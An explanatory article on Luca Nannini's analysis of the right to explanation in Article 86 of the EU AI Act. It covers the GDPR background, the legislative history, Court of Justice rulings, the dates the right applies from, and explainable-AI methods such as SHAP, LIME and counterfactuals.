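# Luca Nannini on transparency and the right to explanation in the EU AI Act

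## Nannini's 2024 papers and the debate they joined

The EU AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689), the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 12 July 2024. Article 86 creates a right to explanation, which lets a person seriously affected by a decision that relied on certain AI systems ask how the system contributed to it. Luca Nannini, an AI governance researcher, analysed this right in two 2024 papers. *Operationalizing Explainable Artificial Intelligence in the European Union Regulatory Ecosystem*, written with Alonso-Moral and other colleagues for the magazine *IEEE Intelligent Systems*, compares explanation duties across EU digital law. *Habemus a Right to an Explanation: so What?* (Nannini, 2024), a single-author paper for AIES, a yearly conference on AI, ethics and society, concentrates on the AI Act. In it, Nannini asks whether the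 right will give people explanations they can use when companies have reasons to disclose little.

Nannini came to the subject from the humanities. His University of Twente profile lists a bachelor's degree from Florence (2017) and a master's in cognitive semiotics from Aarhus (2019). He then did an industrial doctorate at the University of Santiago de Compostela while working as a data analyst in Madrid for Minsait, an IT company in the Indra group. His thesis, *Explainability in Process Mining* (2024), is about software that reconstructs how an organisation works from its event logs. He reviewed 45 studies that applied explanation techniques to such software and found that the researchers cared far more about technical accuracy than about whether anyone in an organisation could use the result. In a chapter on regulation, he similarly argues that EU law requires a lot of documentation from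 providers but sets no concrete standard for explanations to the people affected.

Nannini, who complained in 2024 that the Act had no clear technical standard for explanations, has since been helping to draft one. According to his profile at StandICT.eu, a programme that supports European standards experts, he leads the transparency, accuracy and robustness parts of prEN 18229, a draft standard for the AI Act, and co-leads the part on human oversight. Companies that follow a harmonised European standard are presumed to comply with the law once the Official Journal cites that standard. He also won CEN and CENELEC's Young Researcher Award, a prize from the European standards bodies for theses and other university research that addresses standardisation (*The winners of the Standards+Innovation awards 2025 have been found!*, 2025).

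### Risk levels, roles and terms

The Act sorts AI systems by the harm they could do. *Navigating AI Policy Landscapes* (2025) lists four levels: unacceptable, high, limited, and minimal or no risk. The Act bans uses at the top level, such as social scoring by governments. High-risk systems are legal but subject to requirements for risk assessment, data governance, documentation and human oversight. The main duty for limited-risk systems is disclosure, such as telling people they are talking to a chatbot. For systems with minimal or no risk, companies can sign up to voluntary codes.

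Whether an AI system is high-risk under the Act depends more on its use than its design. In *AI Agents Under EU Law*, Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) apply this to AI agents, systems that plan and carry out several steps with little human involvement. An agent that screens CVs and ranks candidates is high-risk because Annex III of the Act lists recruitment. A customer service agent that looks up orders normally only has to disclose that it is an AI, but the same agent becomes high-risk if a bank builds it into its lending decisions.

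The Act places most duties on providers and deployers. The provider develops the system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. The deployer uses it. In the recruitment case, the software company is the provider, the employer is the deployer, and the job applicant is the affected person. One organisation can be both provider and deployer, and if the software runs on another company's general-purpose model, that company has separate obligations. The division matters for Article 86 because a rejected applicant must ask the employer for an explanation, and the employer may know little about how the software works and depends on what the provider has passed on.

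Transparency and explainability are easy to confuse. Transparency means disclosing information about a system, such as its purpose, limits and accuracy. Explainability means being able to make the system's workings, or one particular output, understandable to a given person. A bank that publishes its credit model's error rate is being transparent, but the error rate does not tell a customer why the bank refused them credit. Nannini was already making this point as a doctoral student in 2022, when he told Mueller in *5 Q's for Luca Nannini, Explainable AI researcher* that disclosure does not guarantee that relevant information is communicated. Irrelevant signals can mislead people, and too much detail can overwhelm them.

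A third term, interpretability, is less settled. In that interview Nannini called it an intrinsic property of a system. A year later Nannini, Balayn and Smith (2023), in *Explainability in AI Policies*, defined it as a human ability to understand how a system functions. They also reported that people who write AI standards haven't agreed on a definition of either interpretability or explainability.

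The 2024 papers build on that 2023 review. Nannini and his two co-authors collected policy communications, reports, regulations and standards from the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom, from 2018 onwards. They identified recurring themes and compared them with the research literature to find gaps. They concluded that governments often work with coarse notions of what an explanation is. They suggested that this happens because officials treat explanation mainly as a tool for managing risk, and because researchers themselves do not agree on what counts as a valid explanation. They worried that loose wording lets whoever has to supply an explanation choose which one to give, and that companies could then claim to be ethical with little effort.

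### The dispute over the GDPR

People had looked for a right to explanation in EU law before the AI Act. Cotogni (2024), in *The Explainability of Automated Decision-Making*, traces the EU's rules on automated decisions to the 1995 Data Protection Directive. Its successor, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), has applied since May 2018, but scholars began arguing over it in 2016.

Under Articles 13 and 14 of the GDPR, an organisation that makes certain automated decisions about people must tell them so and give them "meaningful information about the logic involved". Article 15 entitles people to the same information on request. Article 22 protects people from decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects. Exceptions include decisions that are necessary for a contract or made with the person's consent. In those two cases, Article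 22(3) requires safeguards that include at least human intervention and a chance for the person to state their view and contest the decision.

Recitals are the introductory passages of an EU law. Courts use them to interpret the articles, but they are not binding by themselves. Recital 71 repeats the safeguards of Article 22(3) and adds the right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached after such assessment", words that are missing from Article 22. Selbst and Powles, in *Meaningful information and the right to explanation*, attributed most of the early conflict to this omission.

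Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman opened the debate in 2016 by asserting, without much elaboration, that the GDPR would create a right to explanation. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi (2016), in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist*, answered that the law lacks precise language and well-defined rights and so "runs the risk of being toothless". In their view, it gives people only a right to be informed, which covers the existence of an automated system and how it works in general, but not the reasons for a particular decision. They also saw a loophole in the word "solely" in Article 22. On a narrow reading, the article would not apply if an employee glanced at each result before confirming it.

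In 2017, Selbst and Powles argued that both camps had neglected the most relevant provisions, Articles 13 to 15, which are binding. In their view, a right to meaningful information about the logic of a decision is a right to explanation, whatever it is called. The information has to be meaningful to the person who receives it, presumably someone without technical training, and good enough to act on, for instance by letting her tell whether she has a discrimination claim. Beyond that they wanted flexibility, because a fixed rule, such as requiring every explanation to list the principal factors, could shut out neural networks that can be usefully explained in another way. They accepted that nobody may lawfully use a technology for such decisions if it cannot meet the legal requirement at all. On the loophole, they pointed to draft guidelines in which Europe's data protection authorities said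 that token human involvement does not count.

The omission from Article 22 is a strong argument against finding the right there, since the legislators had the wording available and put it only in the recital. It is a much weaker argument against finding the right in Articles 13 to 15. In those articles, "the logic involved" could mean the logic of the system in general or of the individual decision. The wording alone does not settle which, so Selbst and Powles rely on the purpose of the law to decide.

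In the AIES paper, Nannini groups Selbst and Powles with Goodman and Flaxman, against Wachter and her co-authors, and does not take a side. The grouping fairly reflects Selbst and Powles's conclusion but hides how much they disliked the way both earlier papers had framed the question. Nannini's previous work leaned towards the sceptics. The 2023 review calls the GDPR's provisions closer to an "illusion of remedy" than to something a person could use in court, and in the IEEE paper Nannini and colleagues stress that the right to explanation is mentioned only once, in a non-binding recital.

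The Court of Justice of the EU has since moved the law towards the affected person. In the SCHUFA case of December 2023, which concerned a German credit agency, it held that an automated credit score is itself a decision under Article 22 if the lender draws strongly on it. This makes it harder to avoid Article 22 by splitting the work between a scoring company and a bank. By 2025, *A Procedural Sedative*, by Metikoš, treated the GDPR's right to an explanation as existing law whose content the Court had been filling in. In the AI Act, by contrast, legislators named the right outright, so Dirutigliano and Baldini call it explicit.

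### How the right entered the AI Act

The European Commission's proposal of April 2021 had no article on a right to explanation. Its Article 13 required high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output, but provided nothing for the people affected by that output. The European Parliament's Committee on Legal Affairs first tried to add a right to explanation in September 2022, with an amendment numbered Article 69(c). The Council, which represents the member states' governments, left it out of its common position that November.

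Parliament then adopted the right as Article 68(c) of its negotiating position on 14 June 2023. (A footnote in the AIES paper dates this to the end of 2023, but the paper's reference list gives the June date.) The article stayed in the text through the negotiations, which ended in a deal in December 2023, and the member states endorsed the text in February 2024. In April 2024 a corrigendum, the last round of legal corrections, renumbered Article 68(c) as Article 86.

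Parliament had less success with an amendment to Article 13 that would have required that providers and users could "reasonably understand" how a high-risk system functions. The negotiators removed it from that article, though traces of it remain in Article 14 and the recitals. Parliament's version of Article 68(c) covered the role of the AI system, the main parameters of the decision and the related input data. The final version covers the system's role and "the main elements of the decision taken", but does not mention input data.

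### How Nannini studied the law

For the IEEE paper, Nannini and his four co-authors searched EUR-Lex, the EU's database of legislation, for binding rules on data, AI and online platforms. They kept the texts with provisions on algorithmic transparency or explainability, extracted the relevant articles and recitals, and sorted them through repeated rounds of coding by several researchers. They produced a table of fourteen entries from five laws or proposals: the GDPR, the AI Act, the proposed AI Liability Directive (which the Commission withdrew in 2025), the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act. Each entry records who gives the explanation, who receives it, and what it is about (data, the technical process, or the business choices behind the system). The table also distinguishes explicit duties from ambiguous ones.

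An individual receives the explanation in six of the fourteen entries, and an auditor or public authority receives it in another six. The other two, Articles 13 and 14 of the AI Act, concern the interpretation of a system's output. Article 68(c) is the only entry explicitly marked for data, process and business, so it looks like the broadest explanation duty in EU digital law.

The co-authors say they analysed the February 2024 text, yet they describe Article 68(c) with the parameters and input data of Parliament's 2023 version. Their table marks data as explicitly covered, which is hard to reconcile with the final wording, as is part of their worked example, in which a rejected job applicant could ask which personal and training data a hiring system had used. The table also counts deployers as providers, so it cannot show that Article 86 places the duty to explain on the deployer.

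Nannini addresses three questions in the AIES paper: how the scholarly debate on the right to explanation developed from the GDPR to the AI Act; what transparency and explainability the Act requires, and why those requirements are hard to meet; and how to describe and handle conflicts between explanation and other interests. He answers the third with the Transparency-Explainability Functionality and Tensions (TEFT) framework, which sets out what each party gains and risks from disclosure.

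In April 2024 he searched Scopus, a database of academic literature, for peer-reviewed work from 2016 onwards on the right to explanation or algorithmic transparency in the EU, and followed citations to find more. He excluded papers on other jurisdictions and papers that mention the right without engaging with earlier scholarship. For each paper he kept, he recorded its discipline, main arguments, identified obstacles, proposed solutions, relevance to the TEFT framework, and "friction points", meaning conflicts or ambiguities that could hinder the Act's explainability requirements. He then read the February 2024 text of the Act and the April corrigendum to see which of these frictions remained.

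The published paper gives neither the search terms nor the number of works reviewed, so readers cannot use it alone to repeat the search or tell how common a given objection is among scholars. Nannini refers them to an expanded version with the codebook. He also scored papers for their usefulness to a framework that he then built from them, so the fit between framework and literature is weak evidence that the framework is right. He himself calls the review non-exhaustive and the framework a conceptual tool in need of empirical refinement.

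This kind of reading can still show who owes an explanation to whom, which objections from the GDPR years the new text addresses, and where the Act sets a duty without a way to measure compliance. Learning what employers and banks will actually send to people who ask, and whether those people will understand it, requires evidence from practice. In April 2024 there was none on Article 86 because the Act was not yet in force.

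## Who can obtain an explanation under Article 86

Nannini reads Article 86 together with four other articles of the AI Act because a bank can explain a refused loan only as far as it understands its software. Those articles determine what the bank learns from the provider, how its staff use the system and what it tells customers.

Article 13 requires a high-risk system to be transparent enough for the deployer to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The provider must supply instructions that set out the system's capabilities, limits and accuracy and, where applicable, any features that help to explain an output. Nannini treats this information as the source of the later explanation to the affected person. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) proposes that each output come with a short card presenting an explanation and its limitations,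 which could help with both Article 13 and Article 86.

Under Article 14, the staff who oversee a high-risk system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly and override it. Article 26 requires the deployer to follow the provider's instructions and monitor the system in use. Under Article 50, people who interact directly with certain AI systems, such as chatbots, must know that they are dealing with an AI.

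Someone who fills in an ordinary loan form never talks to an AI, so Article 50 would not alert them to the bank's use of a scoring model. Article 26(11) requires deployers of Annex III systems that make or help make decisions about people to tell those people that the system is being used. Nannini concentrates on the monitoring duty in Article 26 and leaves out this notice, although without it many people would not know that AI was involved in a decision they could ask about.

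Article 86 gives the affected person a claim against the deployer. The person can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and of "the main elements of the decision taken", according to the current text on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk (*Article 86*). Articles 13 and 14 do not give that person a claim. Nannini blurs who owes the explanation when he writes that outputs of high-risk systems remain contestable because people can demand explanations from providers.

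### The five-question test

Nannini turns the conditions of Article 86 into a flowchart with five questions:

1. Does the Act classify the AI system as high-risk?
2. Does one of the exemptions in Article 6(3) apply?
3. Does the deployer's decision have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights?
4. Does the GDPR already provide a right to explanation?
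5. Does the system involve the use or disclosure of trade secrets?

Suppose a bank refuses someone a loan. It uses a credit-scoring model from a software company, and a loan officer looks at the score and the application before signing the refusal.

The model is on the high-risk list because point 5(b) of Annex III covers systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness or establish their credit score, except those that detect financial fraud. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces this point.

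Article 6(3) exempts listed systems that pose no significant risk, for example because they only perform a narrow procedural task or prepare material for a human assessment. But the exemption never covers a system that profiles people. Estimating someone's finances from their personal data is profiling, so the bank cannot rely on the exemption even if it argues that the score only prepares the officer's decision.

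The claim could succeed for other tools, such as one that only sorts job applications into folders, and outsiders will find such claims hard to check. The provider makes the assessment itself and must document its reasoning. National authorities can ask to see the document, but affected persons have no such right. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, also removed the short summary of the provider's grounds from the information entered in the EU database.

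The applicant has a good case on the third question. Recital 71 of the GDPR gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of a significant effect. Article 86 also requires an adverse impact on health, safety or fundamental rights, but the test is whether the applicant considers there to be one. The bank might still dispute that a refused loan affects a fundamental right, and an applicant who suspects discrimination has the clearest answer to that objection.

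The answer to the fourth question depends on what the loan officer does. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) contrasts Article 22 of the GDPR, which concerns solely automated decisions, with Article 86, which concerns decisions taken on the basis of a high-risk system's output. In Nannini's chart, if the officer routinely follows the score, the applicant has a right to information under Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR. If the officer really weighs the case, that right does not apply, but Article 86 may.

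In DATUREX's *Recital 171*, an unofficial copy of the text, the right to an explanation exists where the decision is "based mainly upon the output" of the system. The word "mainly" does not appear in Article 86. If a court followed the recital, Article 86 would help only applicants whose score weighed heavily in the decision, but not so heavily that the GDPR applied instead. A bank whose loan officers review applications carefully could use the recital to argue that it owes an explanation under neither law, but the article's wider wording should prevail because recitals are not binding.

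The chart also covers only the GDPR, whereas Article 86(3) makes the article inapplicable where any EU law provides the same right. One such law is the 2023 Consumer Credit Directive, which member states had to apply from 20 November 2026. It lets consumers ask the lender for a clear explanation of a credit assessment that involved automated processing of personal data, and for a review of the decision. The lender must do this even if a loan officer took part, so the applicant in the example may not need Article 86. The directive gives rejected job applicants no equivalent right.

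The trade secrets question differs from the other four in Nannini's chart because answering "yes" does not tell the applicant whether they will get an explanation. Article 86 contains no specific exception for trade secrets. The chart defines a trade secret as information that is not generally known, has commercial value because it is secret, and is subject to reasonable steps to keep it secret. It also usefully advises companies to protect such information through access restrictions, agreements and security measures, and to remember exceptions such as whistleblowing.

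### Differences from the published text

Nannini's written list of limits on the right omits two that appear in the Official Journal. One is that Article 86(1) excludes systems used as safety components of critical infrastructure, such as road traffic and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity (Annex III, point 2). This exclusion probably denies few people an explanation, since such systems mostly manage networks and are seldom used to make decisions about individuals.

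The omission of Article 86(2) matters more, because under that paragraph the right does not apply where EU law, or national law that complies with EU law, makes an exception or restricts it. A member state could, for instance, try to exempt police risk assessments. In the IEEE paper, Nannini and colleagues did describe this paragraph, but they included a condition, absent from the final article, that such exceptions respect fundamental rights and be necessary and proportionate. National exceptions must still comply with EU law, and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights has its own proportionality test, so the difference is smaller than it looks.

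The content of the explanation changed too. Nannini and his co-authors found the terms "main parameters" and "input data" in Parliament's 2023 version unclear. "Parameters" might mean the features that most affected the model's output, and "input data" might mean the applicant's own details or the data used to train the system. The final text replaced both terms with the vaguer "main elements of the decision taken".

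Under the older wording, the loan applicant could have asked which data the model used and perhaps found that it included a debt they had already repaid. The bank might answer a request under the final wording by saying that the applicant's income was too low for the amount requested. The applicant can still get a copy of their personal data under the GDPR, so they mainly lose the explanation of how that data affected the result.

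One advantage of the new phrase is that the elements of a decision can include the bank's lending rules and the officer's judgement, which a list of model parameters would miss. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) supports such a broad reading. Using the example of credit scoring, it argues that methods for generating explanations are inadequate and that the law needs a wide concept of explanation, tied to whether a decision can be justified.

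Nannini also describes Article 86 as a way to contest opaque decisions, but the article grants only an explanation. According to recital 171, the explanation should give people a basis for exercising their rights, but those rights must come from other laws. BEUC's *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a paper by the European consumer organisation that campaigned for Article 86, also says that explanations must enable consumers to challenge decisions effectively. Article 85 lets people complain to a market surveillance authority about breaches of the Act, which is different from having a bank reconsider a loan decision.

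The people who most need Article 86 will usually have a right to an explanation but no general right to contest the decision. Article 22(3) of the GDPR gives a right to contest only solely automated decisions, and these people rely on Article 86 because a human took a real part in theirs. To contest the decision, they would need a more specific ground, such as discrimination law.

### What the Court of Justice has decided

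Two rulings on the GDPR affect the answers to questions 4 and 5. The first is the SCHUFA judgment (C-634/21), which extended Article 22 to credit scores that lenders rely on heavily. In that case, a lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a score from SCHUFA, a credit agency. SCHUFA told the person the score and outlined how it calculated scores in general, but withheld the weight of each factor as a trade secret.

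Under the judgment, the loan applicant's refusal can still fall under the GDPR even though an officer signed it, if the score largely determined the decision. The ruling, which Nannini reports in a footnote, also narrows the scope of Article 86, because that article applies only to the extent that other EU law does not already provide the right to an explanation.

Article 86 may also leave a gap in cases like SCHUFA, where the agency ran the scoring system and the bank made the decision. The article covers decisions that the deployer takes on the basis of the system's output. The bank could argue that the agency was the deployer, and the agency could argue that the bank made the decision. The Court solved this problem for the GDPR by treating the score as a decision, but it would have to extend that reasoning to the AI Act before an applicant could rely on it there.

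The second ruling, Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22), came on 27 February 2025, after Nannini's paper. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The Court held that Article 15(1)(h) entitles the customer to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their personal data to reach the result. Telling the customer how far different personal data would have changed the result might be enough, but a complex formula or a detailed description of every step is not.

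This makes a "yes" to question 4 much more valuable. The GDPR explanation covers the applicant's own case, not just the general information that Wachter and her co-authors thought the regulation offered, and it comes with a right to contest the decision. An applicant who falls under the GDPR in Nannini's chart may therefore be better off than one who relies on Article 86.

The Court rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access whenever disclosure would endanger a business secret. To withhold information on this ground, a company must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in the individual case. Question 5 should therefore be who decides how much of the secret the person may see.

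The ruling does not directly bind banks when they answer a request under Article 86. Trade secret law looks like a weak basis for a bank to claim an exception under Article 86(2), because the EU's Trade Secrets Directive treats disclosure as lawful where EU or national law requires it. But Article 86 does not set up a procedure like the one in Dun & Bradstreet, so a refused applicant would have to find an authority or court willing to examine the material.

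The Sofia District Court has also asked about Article 86, in a dispute between a mobile phone company and a customer over automatically generated invoices. Five of the seventeen questions it referred in *Case C-806/24, YETTEL BULGARIA* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2025) mention the article. The court asked whether customers have a right to know which algorithm and parameters produced their bills, whether judges can demand the source code and "black box data", and whether a judge may review such automated decisions.

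An answer on source code would matter to every applicant whose bank claims secrecy, but this case may not provide one. The Sofia court sent its questions in November 2024, long before Article 86 applied, and Annex III does not list telephone billing. The Court of Justice could dispose of the Article 86 questions on either ground without explaining what the right contains.

### Criticism of the scope

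*On the relative importance of the AI Act right to explanation* (2024), an opinion piece from the Dutch research programme AlgoSoc, welcomes the right but is cautious about how much it will matter in practice. The list in Annex III supports that caution. BEUC names credit, insurance, jobs and housing as areas where obscure algorithms affect consumers. Annex III covers credit scoring and recruitment, but the only insurance it covers is life and health, and it does not mention tenant screening by private landlords.

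Nannini shares this concern, warning that explanations remain voluntary for many systems below the high-risk level, even though these can also treat minorities unfairly. Within the Annex III areas, however, Article 86 covers more decisions than the GDPR because it includes those in which a human was meaningfully involved. The criticism that the right is narrow therefore applies more to the sectors it covers than to the kinds of decision.

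Overlapping laws are a separate problem. In the loan example, a single refusal can fall under the GDPR, consumer credit law and the AI Act, which set different conditions and may require different companies to give the explanation. Nannini cites De Gregorio and Demková, who call for clarity about how the remedies in EU digital law fit together. He acknowledges the difficulty in his literature review, but his test reduces it to one question about the GDPR.

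Nnawuchi and George (2024) criticize Article 86 in the title of their paper, *A grand entrance without a blueprint*. Their criticism fits Nannini's complaint that the Act does not specify what a sufficient explanation contains. The Dun & Bradstreet ruling partly specifies this, but only for the GDPR.

Nannini discusses the fuller models that Kaminski and Malgieri had each developed for the GDPR before they wrote *The Right to Explanation in the AI Act* (2026) together. Malgieri and Comandé wanted "legibility", which combines openness about a system's logic and architecture with an understandable account of the individual decision. Kaminski described layers of transparency, in which individuals receive meaningful information and regulators see more. The AI Act is closer to Kaminski's model, since Article 86 gives the loan applicant an account of one decision, while the technical documentation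 goes to authorities. This supports Nannini's decision to read the five articles as a system, but it also means that the applicant depends on others to make good use of the information the applicant doesn't see.

### When the right applies

Nannini expected the high-risk requirements to apply fully from August 2026. Regulation 2026/1744 postponed many of them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. For Annex III systems, Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III now apply from 2 December 2027. Those sections contain the classification rules in Article 6 and the duties in Articles 13, 14 and 26.

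Formally, the right to explanation in Article 86 was not postponed. The amendment does not change Article 86, which is in Chapter IX, so it still falls under the general date in Article 113, 2 August 2026. The law firm Steptoe's summary, *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*, confirms that the amendment leaves the dates of other obligations unchanged.

Article 86 may have little to apply to in practice before December 2027. It covers high-risk systems listed in Annex III, but the rule that makes a listed system high-risk, Article 6(2), is among those postponed. A bank could therefore argue that no system is legally high-risk yet. An applicant could reply that Annex III is already headed "High-risk AI systems" and that legislators could have delayed Article 86 if they had wanted to.

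Even if the applicant wins that argument, Article 111(2) is another obstacle. As amended, it applies the Act to operators of high-risk systems already on the market before the new start date only if the systems' designs change significantly from that date on. The Act defines "operator" to include deployers, so Article 111(2), read literally, exempts a bank from Article 86 for any scoring model it uses today, even after December 2027, as long as the model's design does not change significantly. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the designs do not change.

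Recital 39 of the amending regulation could support a narrower reading. It describes the clause as a grace period that gives providers time and lets them keep selling an unchanged design without new certification. Neither purpose requires denying a bank's customers an explanation. But the article refers to the whole Regulation and to all operators, so a court would have to depart from its wording to help a loan applicant. Someone refused a loan in December 2026 has a safer claim under the GDPR or consumer credit law.

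## Why the duties may not produce useful explanations

Nannini argues that the Act gives an employer or bank little help in deciding how to answer a request under Article 86. He says it does not specify what an explanation must contain or how to measure its quality, leaves too much room for confidentiality, gives affected groups little say, and imposes almost no duty to explain systems below the high-risk level. Several articles and recitals he cites do not match the published Act, which weakens his arguments about confidentiality and participation most.

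### The gaps in the text

Nannini notes that no technical standard defines how much transparency is enough under Article 13. A provider could report its hiring software's average accuracy and leave the employer unable to say why one CV ranked low. He cites Article 13(3)(b)(ii), which covers accuracy. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* shows that points (iv) and (vii) cover explaining and interpreting outputs, but only "where applicable". Nannini also calls the documentation duty in Article 11 unspecific, which is an overstatement, because Annex IV requires providers to document the system's general logic and main design choices. However, this documentation goes to authorities, so it doesn't give the applicant an explanation.

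Nannini's argument about the quality of explanations is stronger. The Act has no metric for whether an explanation is relevant, complete or usable. Article 72 requires providers to monitor their systems after sale but does not mention explanations, and Article 26 does not specify how deployers should check them. Two employers could send applicants very different letters and both claim to comply. Nannini cites one way to find such problems early. Heymans and colleagues had stakeholders try out compliance documents for high-risk systems, which exposed ambiguous and inaccessible passages.

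Nannini argues that extensive exceptions for commercial secrets could make explanations merely token. He cites Articles 7, 11, 53, 55 and 78, but none of them lets an employer withhold an explanation from a rejected applicant. Article 7 lets the Commission amend the high-risk list, Article 11 concerns technical documentation, and Articles 53 and 55 concern general-purpose models. Article 78 protects trade secrets, but mainly by requiring authorities and others who obtain them while applying the Act to keep them confidential. His concern still holds in practice, because a company can say little, call the rest a secret, and leave the applicant unable to judge whether that is true.

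Courts have dealt with such a refusal under the GDPR. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on three sets of requests by Uber and Ola ride-hailing drivers for their personal data and information about automated decisions. In one case, Uber had deactivated the drivers' accounts. By Nannini's account, the court found several violations of the drivers' rights, including where algorithms had helped terminate accounts. It also held that trade secrets did not justify denying drivers access to their data.

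The rulings, like the later Dun & Bradstreet judgment, make it risky to refuse an explanation outright. They help less against a thin explanation, because someone has to go to court to show that it is thin. Nannini notes that workers still struggle to see how platforms process their data, and credits the campaign group Worker Info Exchange with supporting the drivers. A lone job applicant seldom has such support. Uber and Ola also ran their own platforms, whereas an employer often depends on its software provider for the information needed to explain a decision. Platform workers now have a more specific remedy. The Platform Work Directive, which member states had to implement by 2 December 2026, gives them a right to an explanation even when an automated system only supported the decision.

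Nannini also argues that oversight involves providers, deployers and regulators but not the people affected, so companies could use explanations for public relations. He cites recital 171 and Article 67, but the recital concerns the right to explanation itself, and the article creates an advisory forum that includes civil society. Article 26(7) also requires employers to inform workers' representatives before using high-risk AI at work, and the Act enables consumer organisations to bring collective actions. Nannini is therefore wrong that broader participation is absent, but none of these provisions lets affected groups help decide what an explanation should contain.

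Nannini worries about bias in lower-risk systems. He correctly reads the AI Act as leaving their providers mostly with voluntary codes under Article 95 and the disclosure duties in Article 50, and he accepts that this spares small companies some costs. Other EU laws cover part of the gap. The GDPR's rules on solely automated decisions apply at any risk level, and Article 27 of the Digital Services Act requires online platforms to tell users the main parameters of their recommender systems.

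### What an auditor, an applicant and a court need

In the IEEE paper, Nannini and colleagues imagine an online platform that uses AI to advertise jobs and screen candidates. An auditor wants to know whether the system treats groups of candidates lawfully. A rejected applicant wants to know what happened in their own case, and a court needs evidence that both sides can challenge.

For the auditor, the paper suggests a generalised additive model, which calculates a score by adding up a separate contribution from each input:

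score = baseline + f₁(experience) + f₂(test result) + f₃(career gap) + …

The auditor can plot each function and see, for instance, how the score falls as a career gap gets longer. The company can show these curves without revealing its raw parameters. But this only works if the company built an additive model, and many complex systems are deep neural networks. The paper also mentions techniques that let several organisations run an audit together without sharing raw data, though small companies may struggle with the coordination this requires.

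The applicant could receive an explanation from LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations). LIME makes many slightly altered copies of the applicant's data, runs them through the system and fits a simple linear model to the results. This gives a short list of factors that mattered in cases close to the applicant's own. Because LIME alters the copies at random, a second run can produce a different list.

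SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) divides the difference between the applicant's score and the average score among the inputs:

f(x) = average score + Φ₁(x) + Φ₂(x) + … + Φ_d(x)

If the average score is 50 and the applicant scored 38, SHAP might assign +8 to experience and −20 to a career gap. Nannini and colleagues warn that SHAP requires a company to disclose how its whole model works. This seems overstated, since the company can calculate the values by querying the model and send the applicant only the results. A more serious problem is that the applicant would not necessarily have scored 58 without the gap, because removing it can also change the contributions of the other inputs.

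A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have led to a different result, such as two more years of experience. The paper suggests an interactive version in which applicants alter their details and see how the outcome changes. This is the easiest kind of explanation to act on, but it lets people learn to game the system, so the paper recommends access controls and privacy protection. Counterfactuals also often assume that one input can change while the others stay fixed, even though someone who gains two years of experience also gets two years older.

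In the court scenario, rejected applicants bring a class action for discrimination, and the company has to show an auditor which features its model uses and how much weight each has. The scenario relies on the proposed AI Liability Directive, under which a court could have ordered disclosure. The court could also have presumed a causal link if the company had breached a duty, the breach had probably influenced the output, and the output had caused the damage. Nannini and colleagues feared that companies would avoid explainable AI (XAI) methods because the results could become evidence against them.

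*AI Agents Under EU Law*, by Nannini and colleagues, reports that the Official Journal of 6 October 2025 recorded the proposal's withdrawal. It also notes that the revised Product Liability Directive covers AI. That directive does not compensate people for discrimination alone, however, so it would not replace the proposal in the hiring case. The applicants would have to rely on equality law, which shifts the burden of proof to the employer once the applicants establish facts that suggest discrimination.

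The IEEE paper also suggests that a company could use counterfactuals to show that it did not discriminate. This is weak evidence because the result may stay the same when the company changes "female" to "male" in one application, even if the system disadvantages women by penalising career gaps. In the AIES paper, Nannini cites Goodman and Flaxman on the same problem, in which neutral-looking data stands in for race or gender.

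### The case for doing without XAI methods

Panigutti and colleagues argued in *The role of explainable AI in the context of the AI Act* (2023) that a provider may not need explainable AI (XAI) methods. According to Nannini, they used the example of exam-supervision software to show that a provider could meet the transparency and oversight requirements through thorough documentation, instructions for use and organisational measures. They also cautioned that XAI explanations can be unstable, that no standard framework exists for evaluating them, and that they can make staff rely too heavily on the AI's suggestions.

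This reply works well for Articles 13 and 14, since neither prescribes a technique, but less well for Article 86, which legislators had not yet settled when the paper appeared. Good records could show a student that the software flagged the exam and that an examiner then watched the recording, but not necessarily which movements or sounds triggered the flag. If the examiner based the decision on that flag, the student would still not know one of the main elements of the decision.

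### Two technical studies from 2026

Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026), in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, compared ten XAI methods with the Act's requirements. They chose methods that appeared in at least ten of 30 survey papers, and a legal expert on the team translated the articles into technical properties. On their reading, an explanation under Article 86 should include every factor that influenced the result and no others, stay stable across similar cases and be short. They give resistance to manipulation half weight. They do not think Article 86 requires a complete account of the model's reasoning.

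The researchers scored each method from 1 to 5 on each property. ChatGPT-4o generated the first scores, and the researchers changed all of them after reviewing the literature. They then converted the scores to a scale with a maximum of 1 and averaged three categories: faithfulness to the model, robustness and brevity. The paper lists only the leading methods for each article, but its formula and property scores can also be used to calculate results for LIME and for DiCE, a method that generates counterfactuals. Anchors, also in the table, produces short if-then rules.

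| Method | Faithfulness | Robustness | Brevity | Overall for Article 86 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Anchors | 0.70 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| DiCE | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| LIME | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

SHAP ranks first even though its explanations are longer than those of Anchors or DiCE. Sovrano and colleagues found that the rankings stayed the same when they changed the legal weights by up to 0.2. But they did not vary the property scores, which depend most on their own judgement, or test whether applicants understand the explanations. They describe the results as a guide to promising methods, not as proof of compliance.

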